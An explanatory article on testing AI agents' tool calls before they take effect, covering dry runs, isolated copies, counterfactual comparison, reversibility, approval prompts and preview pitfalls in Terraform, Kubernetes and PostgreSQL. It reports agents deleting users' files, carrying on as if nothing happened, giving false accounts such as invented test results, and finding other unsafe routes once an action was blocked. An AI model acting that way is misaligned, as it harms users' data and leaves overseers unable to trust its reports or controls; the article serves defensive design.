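# Testing an AI agent's actions before they take effect: dry runs, counterfactual assessment and isolated environments

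## What a test can show before an action takes effect

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls over several steps. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, edit a file, query a database or use an outside service. Some tool calls make changes that can't be undone, so developers want to know what an action would do before it happens. Three methods give partial answers. In a dry run, the tool that would carry out the action returns a preview without changing the real data. In an isolated environment, the action is executed in a separate system that should have no route to live data or outside parties. A counterfactual assessment estimates how the outcome would differ between the action and a stated alternative, such as doing nothing. "Test before impact" describes all three methods but is not a standard term.

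The need is easiest to see in coding agents, which often work directly on people's own files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a total or partial permanent loss. Among those that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% said the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People post such reports when something has gone badly, so these percentages do not measure how often agents cause damage. They do suggest that neither the agent nor an undo function offers much protection once the damage is done.

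### One deletion, step by step

In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On Linux and macOS, the shell treats an unescaped tilde as shorthand for the user's home directory. The agent did not escape the character, so the command deleted the home directory.

A model cannot touch a disk itself. A program around it, the harness, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. A deletion therefore passes through several hands:

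1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model generates a tool call, here a shell command to remove "~". So far only text exists.
3. The harness may compare the command with a list of rules, or ask the user to approve it.
4. The harness passes the command to the shell, the shell expands the tilde, and the operating system removes the files.
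5. The harness returns the output to the model, which generates its next call. A session can go round this loop hundreds of times.

The missing files are a side effect, which is any change a tool call makes outside the model's own text. The commit is the moment when that change becomes lasting or visible to others. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places the commit at the point where the software running the agent can no longer roll the change back automatically. An email commits when it is sent. An ordinary deletion commits during step 4, at the same time as the side effect itself, so there is no time to inspect the damage and cancel the deletion. Staged execution creates that time by running the command against a private layer over the real data.

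All three tests usually go between step 2 and step 4, when the command exists but has not yet run on the live system. Checks can also go elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues sort existing defences into five positions: before the model plans anything, when the harness dispatches a tool call, during confined execution, just before effects leave the system, and afterwards, as recovery or audit. An early check can still prevent harm, but it has little besides text to go on, and waiting to see the actual effects may make it too late to stop them.

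The text of a command or tool call is a poor guide to its effect. A filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` doesn't block the many other ways to delete a file, such as a line of Python. An approval prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues found that filters that match a command's wording but miss its effect were among the causes in 52 of their 290 reports. Text can also make a harmless call look harmful. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety study of models that call tools, gives the example of a call that filters job candidates by a field no candidate record contains. A reader would probably label the call harmful, but it would do nothing when executed. The researchers therefore ran the stored tool calls against a representative state to see what changed.

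### The three tests in one notation

Let s be the live state, meaning the real data and systems as they are when the action would run, and let a be the action. The real result is T(s, a). Running a is the only way to know this result for certain, but by then it is too late to prevent it. Each test therefore offers a substitute for the real result.

In a **dry run**, the tool computes a forecast D(s, a) from the live state s without executing the action a. For the deletion, a useful preview would list the paths it would delete, and a list beginning with the home directory would have revealed the error. The practice is older than AI agents. The tutorial *Dry-Run* traces it to preview options in rsync (which copies files), apt (which installs software) and Terraform (which sets up cloud infrastructure). Some tools, including the standard `rm` command, don't offer a dry run, so someone would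 have to build the preview, for instance by having the shell print the expanded command.

In an isolated environment, the action executes on a copied state s′, and the tester observes T(s′, a). *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, runs each tool call in a container without network access and records how the files changed. In one of its tasks, a tool for relocating data and a tool for reclaiming space both look plausible from their descriptions. The recorded changes show that the first makes a limited move and adds a harmless log entry, while the second deletes a shared cache directory.

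The word "sandbox" causes some confusion because people use it both for a separate copy and for a restriction on live work. Several coding agents run shell commands in the second kind of sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. The files within reach are still the real ones, and Zhong and colleagues report agents deleting them. Such a restriction limits how far damage can spread, but it does not let anyone test an action before it takes effect.

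A **counterfactual assessment** finds the difference between T(s, a) and T(s, b), where b is a baseline action chosen for comparison. If b is "do nothing", the difference for the faulty deletion is everything in the home directory. If b is "move the file to the trash", the difference also includes whether the user can get the file back. The difference is a list of what would not be the same, and it becomes a number only if someone scores the outcomes. The estimates of T(s, a) and T(s, b) can come from two dry runs, two isolated copies, or a world model, which predicts an environment's next state from its present state and an action. Counterfactual assessment is therefore a way of comparing results, while dry runs and isolated environments are ways of obtaining them.

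Researchers in causal inference use "counterfactual" more narrowly, to mean what would have happened in a past episode if one decision had been different. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes this from a forecast for an alternative action a′, written p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the outcome and H the history so far. A strict counterfactual is p(Y<sub>a′</sub> | H, F⁺), where F⁺ is what was observed to follow. F⁺ carries information about hidden circumstances. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat in an unknown current, where the best prediction available before departure is an average over possible currents. A strict counterfactual therefore needs a record of past work. A pending action has no F⁺ yet, so a counterfactual assessment of it is a comparison of two forecasts.

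### Where each test goes wrong

The live state is s₀ at the time of the test and s₁ when the action runs some time later. The outcome that matters is T(s₁, a).

A dry run's forecast, D(s₀, a), can differ from the action's real result, T(s₁, a), for two reasons. The forecast may be incomplete because the tool's preview code leaves out something that the real operation triggers, so D(s₀, a) differs from T(s₀, a). The live state may also change from s₀ to s₁ after the test, which is called drift, and T(s₁, a) may then differ from T(s₀, a).

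If a file drifts after an agent reads it, an edit that would have been correct can corrupt the file without producing an error message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 edits to 224 Python files, applying them in several edit formats after disturbances such as shifting the text by one line. Under that shift, edits that gave their location as line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced, and required an exact match, always either worked or failed with a signal that an agent could act on. Althoubi imposed the shift deliberately, so the figure measures the harm drift does when it occurs, not how often it occurs.

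An isolated environment yields T(s′, a). It is also subject to drift, but its characteristic error is that T(s′, a) differs from T(s₀, a) whenever the copy differs from reality in a way that matters to the action. If the test container has an empty home directory, for example, the faulty deletion removes nothing of value there and passes. Outside services are even harder to copy. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of models that stand in for real environments, lists the difficulty of replicating online services among the main obstacles to learning by trial. A test in a container without a network cannot show how a bank or a mail server would respond.

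A counterfactual assessment estimates the difference between two predicted outcomes, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) work this out in *WhatIf* for robots that handle objects. If the two predicted outcomes each have variance σ² and are independent, their difference has variance 2σ². If both predictions use the same simulated circumstances and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance falls to 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, that is a tenth of the variance with independent predictions. The estimated difference can therefore be more reliable than either prediction alone.

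An error in only one forecast does not cancel out when the two are compared, and even two perfect forecasts leave some questions open. Yang and colleagues prove that records of what happened determine the distribution of outcomes for each action separately, and so the average difference between the actions, but not how often switching would do harm. Suppose two ways of migrating a database each fail in one case out of ten, so the average difference between them is zero. Switching changes nothing if they fail in the same cases, but if they fail in different cases, it rescues one migration in ten and ruins another one in ten.

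World models introduce their own errors. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on predicting which recorded agent actions would be risky. Several identified markedly fewer of the risky actions when they had to predict more than one action ahead. This drop often didn't show in overall accuracy, because most actions are harmless and a model that rarely predicts danger is usually right.

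Comparing an agent with a baseline also doesn't reveal problems that both share. For example, if a new customer-service agent leaks as many records as the old one, the difference in leaked records is zero.

| Test | Is the code executed? | Is the state real? | Do outside parties respond? | What is learned | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | No, only the tool's preview code runs | Yes, as it stands at the time of the preview | No; at most they answer requests to read data | The changes that the tool predicts | Effects missing from the preview; later drift |
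| Isolated environment | Yes | No, it is a copy | No, or only stand-ins do | The changes that the action makes in the copy | Anything the copy lacks or holds differently; later drift |
| Counterfactual assessment | Not necessarily; a model may supply both results | Depends on the source of the two results | Usually not; the estimate has to assume their response | What the action changes relative to the baseline | Errors of the model; harm common to both alternatives; later drift |

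For every row, even exact knowledge of T(s, a) does not settle whether anybody wanted that result. Althoubi's checker establishes whether an action can run as written, validly and unambiguously, but not whether the intended change is the right one. A person or a policy has to supply that judgement.

### A safe action and an agent fit for release

Testing an AI agent can address whether a pending action is safe or whether the agent is fit for release, and people often answer one of these questions when they mean the other. The first is about one action in one state, and its answer holds only until the state changes. The second is about the many actions the agent will take after release, in states that nobody has listed.

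A series of actions can cause harm even if each one is safe on its own. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a service outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password for programs), summarises them, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is a normal part of handling an outage, but together they can publish the key. A test that checks only one call at a time may miss this.

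In one experimental condition, Zhao and colleagues ran each candidate action in a separate sandbox first and gave the results to the agent and to the gate that admits or blocks its actions. With the model Qwen3.5-27B on a set of digital office workflows, the score for keeping within the permitted tools, data and information flows rose from 76.8 to 84.7 out of 100. However, task completion fell from 83.6 to 78.3 and violations still occurred later in the runs, so the benefit of knowing the verified result of the next step did not extend to the whole task.

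*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, includes one on agents that carry out transactions. In that study, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study in a narrow domain, and the review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating, so the result may well not hold elsewhere. It is plausible, though, that a blocked agent tries something else, and testing the blocked action doesn't show what the agent will try next.

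When an agent is tested for release, a single run may not show how it generally behaves, because the same request can lead it to different tool calls on different runs (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). Huo and colleagues also argue that testers should examine the trajectory, the full record of reasoning, tool calls and observations, because a misreading in the first step may surface only dozens of steps later. It is unsettled how many runs and which situations would be enough, and they find no widely accepted standard.

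A developer can use an isolated environment to try one doubtful command on a copy of the real system, or to run an agent through many complete tasks, as *SABER* does. Counterfactual assessment can also be applied to a single action or a whole agent. It compares a pending action with another action or with taking no action. It usually compares an agent with the system now in place. That comparison can use replay, which restarts a recorded piece of work with the new agent, or shadow mode, which gives the new agent live inputs and records its actions without carrying them out.

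Dry runs are mostly limited to the pending action because previewing an action a₁ leaves the state at s. If the agent then proposes a₂, the second preview returns D(s, a₂), whereas the real second step would start from T(s, a₁). For example, if a₁ creates a folder and a₂ moves files into it, the preview of a₂ reports a missing folder. Unless the tool can preview the whole sequence as one plan, each further step widens the gap between the state used for the preview and the state the agent would really be working in.

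## Deciding which actions need a test

Testing every tool call in a long session would slow the agent down and give the user many results to read, most about calls that could do no lasting damage. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample covers only Anthropic's models, and the company could not always tell whether a call affected a real system or a simulation. The result still suggests that a developer who can identify the dangerous calls could leave most of the others untested.

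### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

Four groups are enough for most decisions:

| Group | What recovery takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing, unless the read exposes a secret | Listing a folder, querying a table |
| Reversible at low cost | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file that has a saved copy |
| Reversible with effort | A further action at some cost, or another person's help | Blocking a customer's card, changing access rights |
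| Irreversible | No action restores the earlier situation | Sending an email, deleting the only copy of a file |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a similar scale and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private file can meet all three conditions, but an edit to a public web page fails the last one as soon as a visitor reads it, even if the site keeps every old version.

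An undo command can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edit in all eight trials. Merging the versions preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but edits to the same line needed a human decision.

A tool's name isn't enough to determine which group an action belongs to. In the same study, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Reviewers can also disagree about the right group. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, 75 ratings matched the project's draft labels and 67 were more severe. The project's software therefore treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

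It also matters who can undo the action. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an effect as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state without outside help. Under this definition, deleting a file from a remote store outside the software's control is irreversible, even though the store's owner might have a backup. It is sensible to assume there is no backup before an action runs, when nobody has checked for one.

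Some actions are easy to reverse but can lead to others that aren't. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks creating sub-agents and granting them credentials highest of its twelve classes of action, above moving funds. A user can quickly shut down a sub-agent, but that won't reverse a payment it has already made.

Reads need similar care. If an agent opens a file that contains a password, the harness passes the password to the model, and any later call with network access can send it elsewhere. Even fetching a web page can leak the password, because the requested address can contain it. The owner can change a leaked password but can't undo the disclosure of the file's other contents.

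Waghmare and Sufi compared approval rules by applying them to recorded agent runs. In 29 runs, they could identify the action responsible for a successful attack. A rule that only separated reads from writes would have required approval for 18 of those actions. A rule that also required approval for network access after the agent had read any data would have covered all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, this second rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the first. The recordings can't show whether a user would have refused approval.

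### Evidence from 290 reports of file misuse

The 290 reports in Zhong and colleagues' study of file misuse show more of the damage that tests would need to catch. The researchers took 205 reports from GitHub issues, where users report software problems, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. In total, 158 reports described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work.

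In the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote or otherwise wrongly wrote to files in 44% of cases, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files or secrets. A test that checked only the project folder would have missed that harm.

Among cases where the extent of recovery was known, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair, for instance with version control.

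Only 21% of the agents acknowledged the harm they had done. Another 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but people who never notice a loss don't report it, so the real share of unnoticed damage may be higher.

Public reports help show what a test should look for, but they aren't a random sample of agent use, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an action is to do harm. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, contributed to 21 of the 290 reports, while a wrong action by the model contributed to 130. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a collection of 199 incidents, also found that harm came mostly from agents' own decisions. The two collections may share some cases, but both suggest that a test designed only to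 catch attackers would miss most harmful actions.

### Why command filters and approval prompts fall short

Many harnesses sort actions by the wording of the command. Zhong and colleagues found that the default filter in VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, has 122 rules in about 5,600 lines of code. Even that many rules can't cover every command that produces a given effect. In 77 reports, rules on the harness's file tools failed to cover shell commands, so an agent blocked from opening a file with the reading tool could still print it with `cat`.

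The same command can also have different effects in different situations. `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last recorded version, which destroys any unrecorded changes but is harmless if there are none. `git push` can send code to a team's private repository or publish it to everyone. A database query that begins with `SELECT` looks like a read, but it can call a function that changes data. In each case, the harness has to check the state or the destination as well as the command.

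When a filter can't decide, the harness usually asks the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show only the raw command on a single line, so the user has the same information as the filter and less time to study it. Zhong and colleagues count user review as a contributing cause in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear.

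People who face many such prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are safe. Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

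Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But the stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so they don't explain why refusals became rarer.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but plans come up less often than permission prompts and show more of what the agent intends, which probably helps. Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested a similar idea with 48 participants, using a model to choose a few points during a task to ask for confirmation. Compared with a single check at the end, this cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The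 time saved doesn't measure how much harm the checks would prevent.

A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an action is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A harness that learned from those approvals could allow too many actions. The study recommends that approval prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. The prompts could also list the changes predicted by a dry run.

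Experienced users often supervise an agent by interrupting it rather than approving each action. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well for mistakes that unfold slowly or are easy to reverse, but it comes too late for an email that has already been sent.

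### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose an action has probability p of doing harm, and the harm would cost L. A test costs c to run and catches a share q of harmful actions. It also raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless actions, and each false alarm costs D.

Running the action untested costs pL on average. With the test, the average cost is c, plus p(1 − q)L for the harmful actions it misses, plus (1 − p)fD for false alarms. The test is therefore better than running the action untested when:

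**p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D**

Medicine has long used the same reasoning. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives an equivalent threshold for diagnostic tests and traces part of the calculation to an 1884 paper on tornado forecasts.

Suppose p = 0.002, q = 0.7, c = $0.05, f = 0.05 and D = $2. The right-hand side is then about $0.15. If the action could destroy a database worth $20,000, the left-hand side is $28 and the test is clearly worthwhile. If the worst outcome is losing a scratch file that takes $5 of someone's time to recreate, the left-hand side is $0.007 and the test is not worth running. The two sides are equal when L is about $107.

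The four groups help to estimate L, which is roughly the time and money needed to recover plus any harm done in the meantime if the action is reversible, and the whole loss if it isn't. Making a backup first can therefore remove the need for a test, provided someone has confirmed that the backup exists and covers everything the action could change.

The rule compares testing only with running the action untested, but withholding the action may be better than either. In the $20,000 example, the harmful actions that the test misses still cost $12 per action on average. If withholding a harmless action costs only $2, withholding every such action is cheaper than testing it. Böttcher and Felder's framework has a corresponding upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat the patient without waiting for a test.

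False alarms matter more than the small value of f suggests, because nearly all actions are harmless. Among 1,000 actions in the example, the test flags 1.4 of the 2 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones. If a tired reviewer then stops only 13.6% of the flagged harmful actions, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the benefit falls from $28 to about $3.80 and the break-even loss rises from $107 to nearly $790. A test whose result never changes the decision has no benefit, a point that *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* makes about medical testing.

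False-alarm rates can be much lower. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that its automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary work. The check missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It judges the tool calls and the user's messages without running anything, so these rates don't apply to dry runs or isolated environments.

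### When the probability of harm is unknown

Usually nobody knows p, but the developer can solve the rule for the value at which the test breaks even, (c + fD) / (qL + fD), and ask whether the real probability is likely to be higher. With the same numbers, the break-even probability is about 1 in 93,000 for the database and about 1 in 24 for the scratch file. Developers should test the database action, because few of them could be confident that an agent will damage a database less than once in 93,000 attempts. They can skip the test for the scratch file unless they expect harm more than about once in 24 attempts.

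If the costs are harder to state than the probability of harm, p, the calculation can start from p instead. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) calculates (1 − p)/p, the cost ratio at which intervening and not intervening are equally good. At p = 0.002, the ratio is 499, so stopping an action outright is worthwhile if letting a harmful one run costs more than 499 times as much as stopping a harmless one. People can often judge whether that is true without putting a figure on either cost.

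Even a long record of harmless runs may not justify skipping a test. If n comparable and independent runs have produced no harm, the 95% upper limit on p is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 such runs, p could still be as high as 0.3%, far above the break-even probability for the database. Skipping the database test would require about 280,000 harmless runs, while skipping the scratch file test would require only 72. A new model or a new kind of task makes the earlier runs less comparable, so the count may have to start again.

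## How dry runs work and where they mislead

A dry run is often the test that takes the least effort, but developers use the name for anything from logging an intended action to executing it in full and having the database roll it back. A successful dry run may therefore mean that the change looks right, or only that the agent has permission to make it.

### Four kinds of dry run

In the simplest kind of dry run, the harness intercepts the agent's tool call, logs it and returns a fixed reply, called a stub, such as "OK". No part of the real tool runs. The log shows the tool and arguments the agent chose, which is enough to notice an email addressed to the wrong person. It doesn't show whether the service would have accepted the call or what would have changed.

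A second kind of dry run performs only the tool's entry checks. Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual machines, and its `DryRun` parameter checks authorisation without carrying out the operation, according to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*. A request to terminate a machine returns `DryRunOperation` if the user has the required permissions and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. AWS's *dryRun* specifies that both replies are errors, so a harness that treats every error as a failure would misread a permitted action. Neither reply shows what is running on the machine or who depends on it.

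Some services also check the arguments. AWS's key management service does this, and Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature Now Supported by Kinesis* (2026) reports that Amazon added a similar check to its data-streaming service on 1 September 2026. These checks are most useful for changes to access policies. AWS recommends creating a test user, attaching the new policy and sending dry-run requests as that user. If a request that the policy should forbid returns `DryRunOperation`, the policy allows too much. AWS advises waiting five minutes before the test, because policy changes can take several minutes to spread and an earlier result may reflect the old policy.

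A third kind of dry run computes a plan from the live state. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, works from a configuration that describes the infrastructure someone wants. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the configuration and proposes changes that would make them match. The plan can reveal consequences that the request doesn't mention. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, changing one secret value leads Terraform to propose destroying and replacing an object, in this case a randomly generated name, because it can't update the object in place. The same kind of replacement could destroy a database. The plan doesn't show whether destroying an object would break programs outside the configuration.

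Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, puts a dry-run request through most of the steps of a real one. If a request carries `dryRun=All`, the server checks authorisation, fills in defaults, merges the change with the existing object and validates the result. It then returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. However, other programs do much of the work after an object is stored. When a client deletes an object, for example, Kubernetes records a deletion time, and outside programs may then begin cleanup. A dry run stores no deletion time, so it can't show what that cleanup would remove.

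The fourth kind executes a database change and then cancels it. A transaction is a group of database statements that take effect together or not at all. `BEGIN` opens it, `COMMIT` makes the changes permanent and `ROLLBACK` cancels them. The statement runs on the real rows before the rollback, so the database can report how many it changed. The dry run doesn't show what would happen at or after the commit.

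In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the commands `EXPLAIN` and `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` are easy to confuse. According to the manual page *EXPLAIN*, the first shows how the database would carry out a statement and estimates how many rows are involved, while the second executes the statement. An agent that puts `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` in front of a deletion will delete the rows unless it runs the command in a transaction and then rolls it back.

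### A deletion that matches 14,212 rows

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete trial accounts that nobody has used for a year. A recent report puts their number at about 300. The agent writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE plan = 'trial' OR last_login < '2025-10-07';
```

The `OR` should be `AND`. As written, the statement matches every trial account, even those in use, and every account idle for a year, even those of paying customers.

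| Kind of dry run | What it reports about this deletion |
|---|---|
| Stub | The text of the statement, followed by "OK" |
| Permission check | The agent may delete rows from `accounts` |
| Plan from live state | 14,212 rows match the condition |
| Rolled-back transaction | The database deleted 14,212 rows and then restored them |

The first two results would not reveal the mistake. The last two give a count about 47 times the expected 300, which should stop the deletion. This comparison works only because the 300 came from a source other than the statement. If the agent had counted the stale accounts with the same faulty condition, it would also have expected 14,212. A harness could require an expected number and its source before running the preview, and block the action if the preview's count is far from that number.

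Even a count of 300 wouldn't prove the statement correct, since a different mistake could select 300 paying customers. The preview should identify the rows and break down the total by whatever matters to the user. A reviewer who sees that thousands of the accounts have an active subscription would find the error much faster than one who sees only the total.

The count also covers only the table that the statement names. If a database rule deletes an account's invoices along with the account, the 14,212 doesn't include those invoices. It also leaves out changes made by triggers, pieces of code that the database runs automatically when a table changes. PostgreSQL runs a trigger in the same transaction as the statement that set it off, so a rollback cancels the trigger's database changes too. A reviewer will see these changes only if the preview includes a check for them, such as comparing related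 tables before the rollback.

Messages to other programs are harder to preview. A trigger can use PostgreSQL's `NOTIFY` command to announce each deleted account, but the database delivers the announcements only if the transaction commits, as PostgreSQL's *NOTIFY* describes. The preview never commits, so it sends no announcements and can't show what they would set off. If a listening program responds to each announcement by sending a farewell email and cancelling a subscription with a payment company, the real deletion could cause 14,212 emails and as many cancellations, none of which would appear in the preview. Someone who knows which programs listen for these announcements has to add that warning to the tool's output.

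### Stub replies in longer tasks

A stub is more misleading when the agent has to use its reply. Suppose the agent creates a customer account and receives "OK" without an account number. Its next call needs the number, so it may invent one, search for the customer and find nothing, or create the account again. From then on, the log records how the agent copes with a broken service, which is poor evidence of how it would handle the real task. Returning a plausible fake number only postpones the problem until the agent tries to read the account.

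The easiest remedy is to end the preview at the first action that would change something and tell the agent that nothing ran. If the developer needs to see later steps, the agent can submit the whole sequence as one plan, in which step 2 refers to "the account number from step 1" and the harness fills in the number during the real run. Some developers instead let a language model invent the tool's replies, which adds that model's errors to the test.

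Even a good preview leaves the state unchanged, so it checks each step without the effects of earlier ones. In Kubernetes, for example, the client sends a separate request for each object in a list, so an object that depends on an earlier one may fail in the preview but succeed in the real run. A developer who sees such a failure should test the sequence on a copy of the environment before concluding that the plan is wrong.

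### Previews that change something

Kubernetes can pass each request through admission controllers, which modify or reject requests before Kubernetes stores them. *KEP-576*, the design document for Kubernetes' dry run, lists several built-in controllers that could have had side effects, including one that enforces resource quotas. The Kubernetes developers had to make those controllers handle dry runs correctly. Users can also add their own controllers, and one of these might write to a separate database each time it receives a request.

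Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server rejects a dry run unless all the admission controllers explicitly declare that they have no side effects during one. This is a good rule for other tools to copy, although the person who wrote a declaration may be wrong.

A rolled-back transaction can also leave traces. The rollback doesn't return numbers that PostgreSQL has issued from a sequence, the counter that many tables use for their identifiers. If a trigger writes a numbered audit record for each deleted account, the preview uses up 14,212 numbers. The gap is harmless unless somebody needs an unbroken series. The preview also locks the affected rows, so customers who try to update those accounts must wait for the rollback. If a trigger contacts an outside service directly, the rollback can't recall the message, so a developer should read the triggers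 before using this kind of preview and confirm that none of them contacts a service this way. Counting the matching rows with an ordinary query avoids these problems but gives a less complete result.

Dry runs can also cost money and use up capacity. AWS bills a dry run of its key management service as a standard request and counts it against the same quota as real requests. An agent that previewed every call could exhaust the quota needed for real requests.

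In Kubernetes, a request that contains `?dryRun` with no value allows side effects, so an agent that leaves out `=All` makes the change it meant to preview. Kubernetes also requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request, so any agent that can preview a deletion can also perform it. If the harness holds the credentials instead of the agent, it can prevent both problems by adding `dryRun=All` to every request until someone approves the action.

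### Values that do not exist until the real run

Some results, such as a new server's identifier, don't exist until the action runs. Terraform marks these values "(known after apply)" and lists them in a separate field of its machine-readable plan. A Kubernetes dry run fills in some of these values, including random names, identifiers and network addresses, but the real run will probably produce different ones. Marking a value as unknown, as Terraform does, is safer for an agent, which might otherwise copy a temporary address into its next step.

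An unknown value can determine whether the action is safe. In HashiCorp's example of a new virtual machine, the unknown values include whether the machine will receive a public internet address, so a reviewer who wants to keep the machine private can't tell from the plan whether it will be. Stating the setting in the configuration makes it appear in the plan, where the reviewer can approve it. If nobody can set the value in advance, the approval can include a condition, such as "an address on the internal network", for the harness to check before any later step uses the machine.

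A preview can also miss failures that occur only when a transaction commits. PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* describes rules that the database doesn't check until then. Suppose one such rule requires every invoice to belong to an existing account. Deleting an account that still has invoices may appear to succeed in the preview, because the rollback comes before the check, and then fail when the agent tries to commit it. Running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` just before the rollback makes the database run the postponed checks.

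### Drift and approval of an exact plan

The longer a preview waits for approval, the more likely the live state is to change. If relevant changes arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one during a wait of t hours is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. At one change an hour, the chance is about 15% for a ten-minute wait and 86% for a two-hour wait. HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it, and an agent that runs overnight needs that check to be automated.

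Terraform can save a plan to a file and later make only the changes in that file, so the agent can't get approval for one plan and then apply a newly computed one. Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for approval, so the harness has to obtain approval first. Plan files can also contain passwords and other secrets in plain text, even if Terraform hides them on the screen. Anyone who stores plans as a record of approvals needs to restrict access to them.

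A saved plan still needs a version check. A forum reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each Terraform plan records the serial number of the state snapshot it was based on and an identifier for that series of snapshots. Terraform rejects the plan unless both match the latest snapshot. But the snapshot is Terraform's own record of the infrastructure, so an outdated plan can pass the check if someone has changed a server through the cloud provider's website and Terraform hasn't yet updated the record.

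Other features can hide drift during planning. The option `-refresh=false` speeds up planning by skipping the comparison with remote objects, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. A harness should normally forbid this option. According to IBM, newer versions of Terraform report outside changes only if they relate directly to something the plan would modify. This shortens the output, but a reviewer shouldn't take a missing warning as evidence that nothing else has changed.

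In Kubernetes, a client that replaces an object sends back the version it last read, and the server returns a conflict error if the object has changed since. The comparison and the write must happen as one operation. If a harness compares the versions first and then sends an unconditional update, the update can overwrite a change made in between.

This check can be too strict for an object that changes often, because a change to any field produces a conflict. Kubernetes also accepts updates with narrower conditions, such as "proceed only if the number of running copies is still three". These fail less often but miss any change that their author didn't think to test for. For a destructive action, the broad check is usually the better choice, since an unnecessary second preview does much less harm than a wrong deletion.

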